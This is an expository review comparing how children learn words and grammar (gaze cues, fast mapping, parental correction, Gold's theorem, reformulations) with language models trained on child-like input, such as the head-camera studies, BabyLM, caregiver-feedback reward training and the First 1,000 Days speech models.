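A child can also use where the speaker is looking to work out what a word means. Suppose she is playing with one toy while an adult looks at another and says "It's a toma!" If she linked the word to the toy she was looking at, she would learn the wrong name for it. The psychologist Dare Baldwin tested this in the early 1990s and found that by about 18 or 19 months, infants checked where the speaker was looking and linked the new word to the speaker's toy.

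The speaker's gaze narrows the choice of object, but the word could still refer to the toy's colour or one of its parts. The people who watched the silent videos could see the parents' faces and gestures but still failed on most words. Cues from the speaker are probably most useful when combined with other evidence. *The Scope of Usage-Based Theory* reports that a computer model that learned words from scenes performed better when it also used social cues.

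### Choosing the object and remembering the word

A child who correctly picks out an unfamiliar object, such as a garlic press, when asked for a "blicket" may not remember the word later. In *Fast mapping but poor retention by 24-month-old infants*, Horst and Samuelson (2008) repeatedly asked two-year-olds to choose among familiar and unfamiliar objects in this way. The children were excellent at choosing the right object, but five minutes later they were very poor at remembering the names. They could remember some if an adult had also named the object directly.

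Some earlier experiments made the later test easier. They often placed the newly named object among familiar ones, so a child could pick it just because it was new (Wojcik, 2013, *Remembering New Words*). Horst and Samuelson made the wrong choices equally unfamiliar.

*Fast mapping across time* (Vlach and Sandhofer, 2012) measured forgetting over a longer period. Fifty-four three-year-olds played a measuring game with six unfamiliar objects and a few familiar ones, such as a ruler and some pennies. At one point the experimenter said "Let's measure the koba", and nobody used the word again until the test. A different experimenter then put all ten objects on a table and asked for the "koba". A third of the children took the test immediately, a third after a week and a third after a month.

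According to Wojcik, about 70% of the children chose correctly when tested immediately, just over 30% after a week and just over 10% after a month. A child who ignored the four familiar objects and guessed among the others would be right about 17% of the time, so the children tested after a month did no better than chance. Each group had only 18 children, so these percentages are rough, but the drop was large. Adults forgot the word too, although nearly all had known it at first.

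Children remembered the word much better when the experimenter shook the object during the game, repeated its name and had the child say it. Just over 60% of them still remembered it after a month. Vlach and Sandhofer suggest that such help explains why earlier researchers thought children hardly forgot new words. In one earlier experiment they describe, every child still recognised the named object after a week.

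What helps a child pick out the object a new word names doesn't necessarily help her remember the name. *Where's the Advantage?* found that, after five minutes, children remembered names they had worked out by mutual exclusivity no better than other names. Lighting up the right object has helped two-year-olds remember its name, but pointing at it has not. *Slowing Down Fast Mapping* (Kucker, McMurray and Samuelson, 2015) treats understanding a word in the moment and learning it over time as separate processes that affect each other.

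A neural network keeps everything it has learned while it is idle, but a child can forget a new word within a week even if no one teaches her anything that contradicts it. A new memory has to become stable to last, a process called consolidation.

### Many kinds of evidence, little correction

*Constructing language* (Rowland, Westermann and colleagues, 2026; published online 2025) proposes a framework for explaining how children build up a language from what they hear and experience. The Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics' *Brains over Bots* (2025) summarises the argument. Children get information from several senses at once, so a child may see a ball while holding it and hearing its name. They also create their own chances to learn, by crawling towards a toy or pointing at something interesting. As they learn to move, attend and communicate, the evidence available to them changes.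 A language model in pretraining, by contrast, receives the text its developers have chosen.

The framework combines findings that researchers often study separately, and it could explain why no single cue seems to be enough. But it is a proposal for building theories, so researchers still need to determine by experiment how much each kind of evidence contributes, and at what age.

Hardly any of this learning depends on correction. The teacher in the "chromium" experiment never told a child that her meaning was wrong, and the infants who watched the coloured shapes gave no answers to correct. Outside the laboratory, according to *Multiple components of statistical word learning are resource dependent*, children learn many words quickly with little explicit teaching or feedback. Parents sometimes correct a wrong word, but a child who thinks "ball" means the bat also has reason to change her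 mind when someone says "ball" and there is no bat in the room.

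## How often are children corrected, and does it help them?

Parents have reason to correct a child who calls a cat a dog, because the statement is false. They mostly let bad grammar pass when what the child says is true.

The best-known evidence on whether parents correct children's grammar comes from a 1970 study by the psychologists Roger Brown and Camille Hanlon. They studied transcripts of three American children, Adam, Eve and Sarah, talking with their parents at home. The parents' approval depended mostly on whether a remark was true, and hardly at all on its grammar. When Eve said of her mother "He a girl", her mother replied "That's right". Sarah's mother objected to the grammatical sentence "There's the animal farmhouse" because the building was a lighthouse. Brown pointed out that children raised this way still grow up to speak grammatically. He and Hanlon also checked whether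 parents had more trouble understanding badly formed sentences, which would have given the children another reason to improve, but found little difference.

Parents correct wrong words more openly than wrong grammar, because a wrong word usually makes the remark false. If a child points at a cat and says "That's a dog", the remark is false, but "That a cat" is true despite the missing verb. The story of the cat and the dog is about a wrong word, which parents do correct, so it is a poor guide to how children learn to build sentences.

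### Gold's theorem

Brown and Hanlon's finding mattered because of a mathematical result E. Mark Gold had published in 1967. Gold imagined a learner that hears the sentences of a language one at a time and guesses the rules after each. The learner succeeds if it eventually arrives at the right rules and never changes its guess again. It knows beforehand which languages are possible, and it has to succeed on every one, in whatever order the sentences come.

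Suppose the possible languages differ only in how many times speakers can say "very" in a row. One language has a limit of one, another has a limit of two, and so on, and one language has no limit. A learner has heard "very big" and "very very very big", but never more than three in a row. If it guesses that there is no limit and the true limit is three, it has overgeneralised. It can't discover the mistake from correct sentences alone, because they all fit its guess too.

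A more cautious learner could guess that the limit is the longest run it has heard. But if the language has no limit, this learner will keep revising its guess forever. Gold proved that any learner that gets all the limited languages right will fail on the unlimited one for some order of sentences. The difficulty would disappear if someone told the learner which sentences are wrong. The learner could then assume there was no limit until it heard that four in a row is a mistake.

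A child learning English hears both "gave a painting to the museum" and "gave the museum a painting". When she later hears "donated a painting to the museum", she may conclude that she can also say "donated the museum a painting", which most English speakers reject. None of the correct sentences she hears afterwards will contradict this conclusion.

Ramscar and Yarlett (2007) summarise the argument that grew out of this. What children hear is an incomplete guide to the language, so they inevitably form some wrong hypotheses. They seem to need corrective feedback to recover from these, but they don't get the kind they need, and some evidence suggests that they ignore it when they do. Many linguists concluded that children must be born with constraints on the grammars they consider.

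Gold mentioned other possibilities, including that children receive corrections that researchers fail to recognise. His theorem also leaves out how often each sentence occurs. Suppose a child's rule leads her to expect "donated the museum a painting" and "donated a painting to the museum" equally often. If she hears "donate" ten times, always in the second pattern, the chance of that under her rule is only 1 in 1,024. The absence of a sentence she expected is evidence against her rule, even though nobody has corrected her. A language model in pretraining gets this kind of evidence at every token.

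The theorem therefore proves only that a learner without corrections needs some other help, such as frequencies or limits on the rules it considers, not that children need corrections.

### Reformulations and requests to repeat

Parents who don't say "no" to a grammatical mistake may still respond to it. In *Conversation et Reformulation dans l'Acquisition du Langage*, a French two-year-old says that a truck has "neus", meaning *pneus* (tyres). His mother answers "Yes, it has *pneus*, *pneus*", and he repeats the word correctly. She agrees with him about the truck, as Brown and Hanlon would expect, and also supplies the right form. The article reports that adults reformulate 40 to 60% of children's errors this way before age three and a half.

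Chouinard and Clark (2003), in *Adult reformulations of child errors as negative evidence*, analysed recordings of five children between the ages of two and four, three learning English and two learning French. The adults reformulated sentences with errors significantly more often than they repeated correct sentences. They reformulated mistakes in pronunciation, word endings, word choice and sentence structure at similar rates. This is compatible with Brown and Hanlon's results, because Brown and Hanlon counted open disapproval, which falls mainly on false statements, rather than reformulations.

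A reformulation keeps the child's meaning but changes the wording, so the difference shows where the error is. Chouinard and Clark argue that children infer this. The children in the recordings often repeated the corrected part or acknowledged it with "yeah" or "uh-huh", and they objected when the adult had misunderstood them. This is good evidence that they were listening, but not that the correction lasted, since a child who repeats "pneus" straight away may say "neus" again the next morning.

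In 2005, the psychologist Matthew Saxton and colleagues looked for a lasting effect by comparing recordings of 12 two-year-olds, made 12 weeks apart, for 13 kinds of grammatical error. Corrective responses in the first recording were associated with later improvement for three of the 13. For two common errors of sentence structure, however, other records show that children whose parents reformulated more went on to speak less grammatically. Parents may reformulate more because a child makes more mistakes, as Chouinard and Clark found they do with younger children, so neither pattern shows what effect the reformulations had.

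Parents can also react without supplying the right form. In an example from *Learning Grammar from Caregiver Feedback* (Fourtassi, 2026), a child says "Need some milk", the caregiver says "Hm?", and the child tries again with "I need some milk". Saxton and colleagues had proposed that such clarification requests can prompt children to correct themselves. This can work only if the child already knows the better form, at least partly, because "Hm?" contains no information about the missing "I". The caregiver might also just not have heard.

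In *Pragmatic Modelling in Language Learning*, Bala, Heim and colleagues examined how adults reformulate, affirm and model children's questions and answers. They found that the frequency and complexity of this feedback change as children develop.

### Marcus's objection

A parent who says "Hm?" to some grammatical sentences and lets many ungrammatical ones pass gives a noisy signal. Marcus (1993), in *Negative evidence in language acquisition*, calculated that a child relying on such a signal would have to repeat a sentence word for word at least 85 times to decide with reasonable certainty that it was ungrammatical.

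A calculation with invented figures shows why the number is so high. Suppose a parent says "Hm?" after one in five ungrammatical sentences and one in ten grammatical ones. If a child thinks a sentence is equally likely to be grammatical or ungrammatical, and hears "Hm?" after saying it, the odds that it is ungrammatical rise to two to one. If the parent doesn't say "Hm?", which is more common for both kinds of sentence, the odds fall slightly. These gains and losses nearly cancel out, so a child would have to repeat an ungrammatical sentence about 66 times, on average, for the odds to reach 19 to one.

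Marcus also objected that no kind of noisy feedback reaches all children at all ages for all types of error. *Teacher Demonstrations in a BabyLM's Zone of Proximal Development* (Salhan, Gu and colleagues, 2025) cites more recent evidence that some mistakes, such as leaving out the subject, attract more feedback than others. Marcus suspected, too, that the signal might be an artefact of how researchers sort parents' replies. Nearly everything parents say is grammatical, so when they repeat a child's words exactly, those words are usually grammatical too. The pattern would therefore appear in the data even if parents paid no attention to grammar.

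The last point undermines the idea that parents are teaching, but a child could still learn from the pattern. If adults repeat good sentences more often than bad ones, for whatever reason, then a repetition is evidence that a sentence was good. The figure of 85 also depends on the child evaluating each sentence separately. If she treats "donated the museum a painting" and "donated the school a piano" as the same construction, adults' reactions to both count towards one decision. Neural networks combine evidence like this automatically, because a gradient step on one example also changes the network's output for similar ones.

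A child who hears "Hm?" faces the same credit assignment problem as a model that gets one score for a long answer. The parent may have reacted to a missing word, a mispronounced one, or a remark that made no sense in the situation.

### Testing the responses one at a time

Parents mix all these reactions, and researchers can't arrange for one child to hear only clarification requests such as "Hm?" for years while another hears only praise, but they can do this with language models. *Modeling Children's Grammar Learning via Caregiver Feedback in Natural Conversations* (Nikolaus and Fourtassi, journal version 2026) began with clarification requests. *Which Forms of Caregiver Feedback Support Grammar Learning?* (Liu, Schweitzer and Fourtassi, 2026) then compared four kinds of response.

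They first trained small two-layer networks in the style of GPT-2 to predict what caregivers say in CHILDES, an archive of transcripts of conversations with children. They left out the children's own speech. They trained separate networks on 100,000, one million or ten million words.

Next they needed something to take the caregiver's place. For each kind of response, they trained another network, a reward model, on real exchanges from the archive. It read what a child had said and predicted how strongly the caregiver's next remark would show the response in question. Automatic tools supplied the scores for this training, as follows:

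- **Structural alignment** is the reuse of the child's sentence pattern. The tool labels each word with its part of speech and compares neighbouring pairs of labels. If a child says "I eat" and the caregiver says "You eat too", the child's only pair is pronoun–verb and the caregiver's pairs are pronoun–verb and verb–adverb. They share one pair, and the larger set has two, so the score is 1/2.
- **Communicative feedback** consists of acknowledgments such as "okay", which count in the utterance's favour, and clarification requests such as "huh?", which count against it.
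- **Semantic contingency** means staying on the child's topic. The score is the similarity in meaning between the two remarks, as measured by a language model.
- **Affective feedback** is warmth, such as "that's amazing!". The score comes from a program that estimates the emotions in the caregiver's words.

In the last stage, the researchers trained the pretrained networks further, using the reward model's scores for the networks' utterances as rewards. They then used a classifier to assess whether samples of the networks' output were grammatical. They repeated the training from different random starting points, and their statistical analysis accounted for utterance length and invented words.

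| Caregiver response rewarded | Change in probability of a grammatical utterance, 1 million words | Change, 10 million words |
|---|---|---|
| Structural alignment | +0.077 | +0.060 |
| Communicative feedback, both kinds | +0.033 | +0.024 (uncertain) |
| Clarification requests only | +0.050 | +0.031 |
| Acknowledgments only | +0.017 (uncertain) | +0.017 (uncertain) |
| Affective feedback | −0.038 | −0.031 |
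| Semantic contingency | −0.092 | −0.061 |

The changes are relative to the same networks without reward training, and "uncertain" marks changes that were not statistically significant. Reusing the child's sentence pattern helped most, adding 7.7 percentage points at one million words. Avoiding clarification requests helped less. Networks trained on only 100,000 words gave erratic results and often produced non-words, so a learner may need some knowledge of the language before it can benefit from reactions to what it says.

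Liu and colleagues explain why structural alignment works in almost the same terms that Marcus used to dismiss such signals. Competent speakers are more likely to reuse parts of a well-formed sentence, so a reward for being reused favors good grammar on average, even if the parent doesn't intend to teach anything.

The harm done by the reward for staying on topic may have a similar explanation. When a parent turns "he a lion" into "yes, he's a lion", the reply means nearly the same as the child's remark. The scoring tool counts this as a strong response, so the reward model may have learned to reward the kind of utterance that parents correct. Networks rewarded for warmth produced longer utterances, such as "i will put it over here if i put it in there". Producing longer utterances might help a child practise speaking even if it doesn't improve her grammar.

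A reformulation gives a child the right form and shows where the mistake was. Each of the four rewards is a single number for the whole utterance, so the experiment leaves out the kind of feedback that Chouinard and Clark consider most informative.

It also makes the remaining signals less noisy than they are at home. The reward model learned from exchanges with many children, so its predictions average out much of the noise in any single caregiver's reactions. It then scored every utterance for up to 6,000 steps of 1,024 utterances each, or about six million in all. The results show that caregivers' responses contain usable information about grammar, but not that one child could extract it from her own parents' reactions, which is what Marcus questioned with his figure of 85 repetitions.

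### Better sentences, same test scores

Liu and colleagues also tested the networks on minimal pairs, which are nearly identical sentences of which only one is grammatical, such as "The dogs in the park are jumping" and "The dog in the park are jumping". A network passes if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability. The pairs came from two collections, BLiMP and Zorro, and Zorro uses only vocabulary from CHILDES. None of the caregiver rewards reliably improved scores on either collection.

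The training method itself can raise these scores. In a separate condition, the researchers used a reward model that had learned to tell grammatical from ungrammatical sentences in BLiMP and Zorro. This improved both the test scores and the grammar of the sentences the networks produced. Since the reward came from the test material, the result shows what the method could achieve with ideal feedback on those particular sentences, which no caregiver provides.

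A network can speak more grammatically without learning any new grammar, by using simple sentences more often. Suppose half of its utterances are simple ones like "that is a duck", of which 90% are grammatical, and the other half are more varied, of which 50% are grammatical, so that 70% are grammatical overall. If reward training makes it produce the simple kind 80% of the time, the overall figure rises to 82%, although the network is no better at either kind. The samples that Liu and colleagues print from the structural alignment networks include "he is a turtle", "i am a monkey" and "you are a good boy", as well as the ungrammatical "we are a good boy". A few samples can't show whether the networks improved in this way, and the researchers took steps to keep the networks' speech varied, but they agree that more grammatical speech need not mean new grammatical knowledge.

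The tests could also be measuring the wrong things. Fourtassi describes an earlier project in which three people judged the grammar of children's utterances in 20 transcripts, and a model trained on their judgments then coded 276,200 utterances by 321 children. At least 40% of the errors were omissions of something obligatory, like the "I" in "Need some milk". BLiMP and Zorro mostly test other things, so a network could have learned to stop dropping subjects without improving its score on either. To find out, researchers would have to build tests around the mistakes that children and networks make.

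### Other models trained by interaction

In earlier work, Nikolaus and Fourtassi also found that rewarding their models for avoiding clarification requests made the models' speech more grammatical but did not change their scores on difficult grammar tests.

Several groups tried other kinds of interaction in 2025 for BabyLM, an annual competition to train language models on no more than 100 million words. Its interaction track let a model learn partly from the reactions of a larger "teacher" model. *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* (Padovani, Bunzeck and colleagues, 2025) started with a model trained on ten million words of conversation between children and caregivers. It then tested four ways of rewarding the model's replies, including by their similarity to a teacher's reply and by a teacher's rating from 0 to 5. Before the rewards, the model scored 56.1% on BLiMP,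 a grammar test where guessing would give 50%. After them, its scores ranged from 55.1% to 56.4%.

Padovani and colleagues had more success with preference tuning, which trained the model to favour a child's real reply to a caregiver over a random one. The model's accuracy at picking the real reply in new exchanges rose from 64.3% to 68.4%, but its grammar scores did not improve. The researchers describe their work as a pilot study, and some of the reward training was unstable, so better settings might have given better results.

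In *Once Upon a Time*, Mayer Martins, Bashir and colleagues (2025) rewarded a model for its stories, using a teacher model's ratings of readability, coherence and creativity, plus a bonus for length. A model trained on 90 million words of ordinary text, then less than a million words of this interaction, got better ratings than one trained on 500 million words without interaction. However, the same teacher's ratings served as both the reward and the measure of improvement. A model pretrained on only 20 million words learned to write longer stories, but they still scored close to zero.

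Mayer Martins and colleagues found little change on most language tests for their most thoroughly pretrained model. The clearest gain was in tracking where objects are, where accuracy rose from 30.3% to 33.1%. This is a plausible side effect of learning to tell a coherent story.

Salhan and colleagues came closest to imitating reformulations. A teacher model rewrote a small model's replies in adult telephone conversations, and the small model learned to prefer the rewritten versions. Its replies became more grammatical and coherent, though human judges still found most of them inappropriate to the conversation. One version scored 75.7% on BLiMP, against 70.5% for a model in the same comparison that was not trained by interaction. Another version with the same kind of tuning, but that processed a different length of text at once, scored only 55.6%. The five-point gain could be an exception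 to the general pattern, but because the versions differed so much, it may have come from the pretraining.

*BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) reports that no entry in the 2025 interaction track outperformed the models in the main track, which learned without a teacher. The interaction track also had too few entries to justify keeping it separate, so the organisers merged it with the main track for 2026.

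These experiments used different teachers, rewards and models, but in most of them interaction improved the skill that was rewarded or practised, such as telling stories or choosing replies, or a closely related one. Broad gains in grammar have been much harder to obtain. Zhu and colleagues reported a similar result for mathematics, where penalties seemed mainly to refine what a model could already do.

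### How well "trained on corrections" fits

Parents rarely tell a child that her grammar is wrong, so the phrase is misleading if it suggests that they do. It fits better if it includes reformulations, which are frequent in the families that Chouinard and Clark studied, and which children notice. The evidence that reformulations lead to lasting improvement is modest, and nobody has shown that children would fail to learn grammar without them. The phrase fits word learning somewhat better, though children also learn many words without correction.

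"Correction" is a poor description of pretraining, because the language model gets error signals but hasn't produced anything to correct. It describes reward training much better. When the score comes from an automatic check of a mathematical result, it even has the bias that Brown and Hanlon found in parents, because the score depends on whether the answer is right, regardless of how well the solution is written.

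## What does a network learn from the input of a child?

Researchers have long disagreed about whether ordinary talk is enough for a child to learn a language. Nativists such as the linguist Noam Chomsky think she also needs inborn knowledge of how languages work. Others think she needs only a general ability to find patterns. One way to test this is to take a network with random weights, which has no such inborn knowledge, train it on roughly what a child sees and hears, and test what it has learned.

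If the network learns what "ball" means, the input contained enough information for a learner of that kind. This counts against the claim that no learner could learn this without inborn knowledge of language. It doesn't show that children learn without such knowledge, because they may well have it and use it even where another learner can do without it.

Failure proves less than success, since another network or training method might succeed with the same input. How much we can learn about children from either result also depends on how closely the network's input resembles a child's. Unlike an infant, a network that reads transcripts doesn't have to find the words in a stream of sound, but it also lacks physical experience that would make the task easier, such as holding a ball.

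### One boy's head camera

Much of the recent work starts from an experiment that Wai Keen Vong, Brenden Lake and colleagues at New York University published in 2024. They used video from a camera that Sam, an Australian boy, wore on his head at times between the ages of six and 25 months. MIT Technology Review's *This baby with a head camera helped teach an AI* (2024) reports that the 61 hours of video cover about 1% of his waking hours and show his crib, toys, meals and the family's two cats. The researchers paired 600,000 frames with 37,500 utterances by people in the room. The network received the utterances as transcripts totalling about 250,000 words, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Learns Words From a Human Baby’s Perspective, Using Headcam Footage*.

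Many of the pairs are misleading. In one frame, Sam looks at a shape sorter while a parent says "You like the string." In another, an adult's hand covers the blocks the parent is talking about. Nothing in the data indicates which word names an object, or whether that object is in view.

The researchers used contrastive training, which teaches a network to tell real pairs from false ones. One part of the network turns a frame into a list of numbers, and another turns an utterance into a list of the same length. The more alike the lists, the higher the score for that pair. For each frame, the procedure compares the score of the utterance that went with it to the scores of utterances from other moments. Training then proceeds as it does for a network that sorts pictures, with the utterance that went with the frame as the right answer.

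Suppose a frame shows one of the cats, and the candidates are "there's the kitty", "throw the ball" and "time for bed". If the network gives them probabilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, the gaps to close are the same as in the earlier example with cat, dog and cow. A gradient step makes the frame's list more like the list for "there's the kitty" and less like the other two, especially "throw the ball".

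The frame with the shape sorter is paired with a remark about string, so training on that pair changes the network in a useless way. But if people say "ball" more often when a ball is in view than when it isn't, the useful changes add up over thousands of frames and the useless ones largely cancel. This resembles the tallying account of how infants learn words.

The researchers tested the model by having it choose which of four pictures matched a word. For objects Sam had seen, such as a chair in his home or his toy balls, it was right 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. It could also recognise chairs and balls that Sam had never seen, so it hadn't just memorised his. It learned at least 40 words, far fewer than Sam knew by the end of the recordings.

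Lake told MIT Technology Review that this was "genuine word learning". Scientific American reported the suggestion that children may not need a special language mechanism to grasp what words mean. In an article that Portside reposted, the cognitive scientist Heather Bortfeld called the results some of the strongest evidence she had seen that such mechanisms aren't necessary.

This seems fair for the names of visible things. But Chomsky's argument is mostly about grammar, which the experiment did not test. Sceptics also doubted that the model could learn verbs or abstract nouns, and it is hard to see what camera frame would show "want" or "tomorrow".

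Passing the four-option test is also easier than knowing a word. If Sam's ball usually lay on a carpet, a network that had linked "ball" with the carpet would often pick the right picture. Its success with unfamiliar balls makes this link unlikely to be the full explanation, but it could still be relying on roundness or bright colours. A child who used "ball" for oranges and balloons would also do well on many such tests.

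### Eight homes, one model each

Sam's camera recorded only about 1% of his waking life. *The First 1,000 Days (1kD) Project* (Raviv, Hasenfratz and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to record nearly everything at home. The researchers put cameras and microphones in 15 American homes with 17 infants and recorded for 12 to 14 hours a day, over a median of 944 days. Because several devices ran at once in each home, this produced about 1.18 million hours of recordings. Parents could have recordings deleted, and the children can do the same when they turn 18.

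Raviv, Tsyhanov and colleagues then trained a separate model for each of eight of these children (*The Richness of Experience*, 2026). Each model learned from 1,900 to 6,600 hours of speech around its own child, or six to 27 million words. The preprint appeared in March 2026. The journal *Science* had published the study by November, according to a report on the Russian science site N + 1 (Кузнецова–Фантони, 2026, *Нейросеть обучили по аудиозаписям тысячи дней из языковой среды младенцев*). The main findings in that report match those of the preprint.

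These models learn from sound, so they aren't told where words begin or end. An encoder assigns one of 512 labels, which it must develop itself, to every 20 milliseconds of speech. A decoder then learns to predict the next label from the preceding ones, much as a language model predicts the next token. The model trains on the speech day by day, starting with two hours a day and rising to eight by the age of 14 months. At the end of each week, the researchers test it on speech from the following week.

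After 24 months of training, the model of a girl the researchers call Coral had labels that corresponded closely to 38 of the 39 speech sounds of English. The exception was the sound in the middle of "measure", which hardly occurred in the recordings. The other seven models learned 36 to 38 of the sounds, mostly within 12 to 15 months.

The researchers compared the models' vocabulary with the children's using 649 words from the MacArthur-Bates inventory (CDI), a checklist on which parents mark the words their child understands or says. On average, a model reached each milestone, from a tenth of the list to nine-tenths, within about 22 days of the time given by a curve the researchers had fitted to its child's progress.

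But a parent ticks "cat" on the checklist if the child understands the word, whereas the model counts as having learned it once it has confidently predicted the sounds through at least 90% of the word on at least 15 occasions. The model has never seen a cat, and nothing in its training connects the word with an animal. The models show that ordinary household talk contains enough regularity for a learner to pick out recurring words, which extends what Saffran and colleagues found with two minutes of invented syllables. They don't show how a learner works out what a word refers to, which is the problem Quine's rabbit illustrates.

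The parents' reports on understanding also stop at 16 months, so the children's curves are extrapolated beyond that age. The later parts of three models' curves are extrapolated too, because the family recordings used for them provided only 14 to 20 months of training.

The amount of speech mattered a great deal. When Coral's model received 10% of each day's speech, slightly under an hour, it learned none of the checklist words by 24 months. With 30% it learned 80, and with 70% it learned about nine-tenths as many as with all of it. Vong's model learned 40 or more words from only 61 hours in total, but it received the words already separated and spelled out, along with pictures. Much of the task for Coral's model was to find the words in the speech.

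A single pass through even the full recordings was not enough, so the researchers added replay. At the end of each day, the model went back over speech from earlier days, and recent days were the most likely to be repeated. It learned words poorly with only one to five exposures in total but well with about 25 to 30, and more made little difference. Raviv and colleagues liken this process to the replay of memories in a sleeping brain.

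There is a plainer explanation for at least part of the benefit. The number of gradient steps in this training is

steps = hours of speech × number of exposures × updates per hour

At a fixed number of updates per hour, a model that goes through the input 25 times has its weights changed 25 times as often as a model that goes through it once. The researchers also found that the model learned half the checklist sooner when updates were more frequent. Replay may therefore help because the network needs many small updates, whether or not they come at the end of the day. Replay also changes what "the input of a child" means here, since Coral's home provided about ten million words a year, but her model processed about 250 million with 25 exposures.

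The models also weren't trained on the families' actual voices. The home recordings were full of noise and echo, so the researchers transcribed the speech and had a text-to-speech program read the transcripts aloud. The program used eight women's voices for each home, and the voice matched to the mother's read 30% of the segments. If an automatic transcriber couldn't recover the text of a segment, the program tried again. This process removed the background noise and overlapping speech that real infants have to cope with, but it also removed the original melody of the speech, which might help them.

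The match in timing is the least surprising result, because the researchers tuned each model to its child. They set the number of updates per hour so that the model would reach about 100,000 steps at the age when the child's curve passed 50 words. If one child understands 50 words at 10 months and another at 14, their models will reach the same stage of training at 10 and 14 months, even if the two homes sound alike. The researchers also timed the decoder's learning to take off around the age when the child knew half the checklist, and chose the number of exposures that gave the best fit.

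The similar ages at which children and models reached the halfway point are therefore weak evidence for the model. The steepness of the curves would be stronger evidence, but it matched only partly, since the models started learning words slightly late and then learned somewhat faster than the children. A stricter test would fix the settings using some of the families, then predict the progress of a child from another family using only the speech in her home.

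### Raw video from many homes

Vong's model had pictures with transcripts, and the First 1,000 Days models had clean speech without pictures. In *EgoBabyVLM*, Lin, Rust and colleagues (2026) tried to teach networks what words mean from BabyView, a larger collection with 863 hours of video from head cameras worn by children aged six to 30 months. For comparison, they used three other kinds of material, with about 1.1 million words each. They trained a contrastive model, as Vong had done, and a model that learned to write captions on each kind of material.

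The researchers first measured how well the pictures matched the words that went with them, using scores from an existing model trained on pictures and text from the web. They then shuffled the words and scored the pairs again. The match is 0 if the real pairs score no differently from the shuffled ones, and 1 if the two sets of scores don't overlap at all.

| Training material | Match between pictures and words | Contrastive model, % correct | Captioning model, % correct |
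|---|---|---|---|
| Infants' head cameras | 0.012 | 53.6 | 50.5 |
| Adults' wearable cameras | 0.017 | 50.8 | 49.3 |
| Instructional videos | 0.193 | 56.1 | 51.5 |
| Captioned photographs | 0.916 | 66.5 | 61.9 |

The models trained on infants' video scored close to the 50% that guessing would give, so this test detected almost no learning. The same methods did much better with captioned photographs.

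The test, called Machine-DevBench, is more demanding than the one in 2024. Its roughly 3,700 trials use words from the model's own training material, ranging from common to rare. It covers nouns, adjectives and eight grammatical constructions, which depend on how words combine, as in the difference between "the dog chases the cat" and "the cat chases the dog". It uses both realistic and cartoon pictures, whereas the main test in 2024 used objects that Sam had seen. To pass, a model must therefore apply what it has learned well beyond the homes in the videos.

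The harder constructions don't explain the failure, though, because the contrastive model scored only 52.0% on nouns alone. To compare this with the 62% from 2024, suppose a model gets every answer it knows and guesses the rest. A score of 62% with four options then means the model knows about 49% of the answers, while 52% with two options means it knows about 4%.

This result suggests that the success in 2024 depended on favourable conditions, but it doesn't overturn the earlier finding, since nearly everything else differed too. Sam's model learned from one home, where the same few balls and chairs appeared repeatedly. BabyView pools many homes, and a program transcribed the speech automatically. Lin and colleagues also note that questions remain about how robust and general the learning in the 2024 experiment was.

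To test whether the poor match between pictures and words was to blame, the researchers put captions on the wrong photographs. With a quarter of the captions misplaced, the contrastive model's score fell only from 66.5% to 65.9%. It was 64.6% with half misplaced and 61.2% with three-quarters misplaced, and it dropped to chance only when every caption was wrong. The method therefore works despite many false pairs as long as a minority are good, but the infants' video seems to contain hardly any good pairs.

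A child in the same room may get more information than the network does. The researchers paired each utterance with frames from the moment someone said it, but people often talk about what has just happened or is about to happen. A child who saw the ball roll under the sofa can learn from "Where did the ball go?", but the sentence is misleading for a network that gets a frame without a ball. Lin and colleagues suggest networks that follow events over longer stretches, use the speaker's gaze and gestures, and connect words with actions.

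They have turned the problem into a public challenge in which models may train only on BabyView. They write that progress would show that the main obstacle is the learning method, not the amount of data. That would be a fair conclusion, but continued failure would be harder to interpret, because video doesn't record what a child felt in her hands or was trying to do.

Lin and colleagues also found that seeing pictures didn't help these networks with language itself, contrary to the common idea that seeing things helps a learner in this way. The contrastive model's text part scored 72.4% on tests of grammar and word use after training on the words in BabyView alone, and 71.4% after training on the pictures as well.

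### Grammar from 10 or 100 million words

Small networks have learned grammar from text alone better than they have learned word meanings from video. Most of the evidence comes from the main tracks of the BabyLM competition, which began in 2023 and limit models to 10 million or 100 million words, whereas commercial language models train on trillions. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) cites an estimate that children have heard about 50 million words by the age of five, when their grammar is already much like an adult's.

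The best result Bazin and colleagues found on BLiMP, the test that pairs grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, is 81% with ten million words of training and 86% with 100 million. Individual people agree with the expected answers nearly 90% of the time, and the majority answer of a group is right for 96% of the pairs. So a network with no built-in grammar can learn a great deal from about as many words as a child hears, and most of that learning comes from the first ten million.

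Both records belong to a model called GPT-BERT, which trains partly by filling in blanks. It can use the words after a blank as well as those before it, which a child listening to a sentence can't do. GPT-2, which predicts only from preceding words, reached 75% with 100 million words of training text.

Nativists usually have rarer patterns in mind than most of those in BLiMP. To turn "The cat can jump" into a question, an English speaker says "Can the cat jump?" A child could infer from this that she should move the first auxiliary verb (such as "can" or "is") to the front, or that she should move the auxiliary of the main clause. For "The cat that is sleeping can jump", the first rule gives "Is the cat that sleeping can jump?" and the second gives the correct "Can the cat that is sleeping jump?" According to the nativist argument, children hear too few questions like this to learn the right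 rule from them, yet they learn it.

The small networks do badly on patterns like these. Aditya Yedetore and colleagues trained networks on CHILDES in 2023 and found that they didn't follow the main-clause rule. GPT-2 models trained on ten million words scored 65% on PoSH-Bench, a newer set of pairs that focuses on patterns from this debate. They scored barely above chance on the pairs that involve questions, and training on 50 million words didn't help. In another test, most BabyLM entries tended to classify sentences by surface features, such as whether "the" comes before "a", rather than by grammatical ones, such as the form of the main verb.

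Bazin and colleagues therefore reject psychologist Steven Piantadosi's 2023 claim that language models have refuted Chomsky's approach. A network that masters these patterns only after reading trillions of words doesn't show that a child's input would be enough. They also say that the failures don't prove that children have inborn grammar. Other networks might learn the patterns from the same words, or the same networks might learn them if given information that a transcript omits.

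They also question how childlike the training is. The rules limit the number of words but leave much of the content open. Only about 10% of one winning model's training material was speech to children, and another winning model used none. Since 2025 the rules have allowed a model to go through its text up to ten times, so one with 100 million words can process a billion. The organisers had defended repetition by arguing that people remember what they have heard and can keep learning from it. Bazin and colleagues object that nobody has justified this as an account of how children learn grammar. The replay in the First 1,000 Days models raises the same problem.

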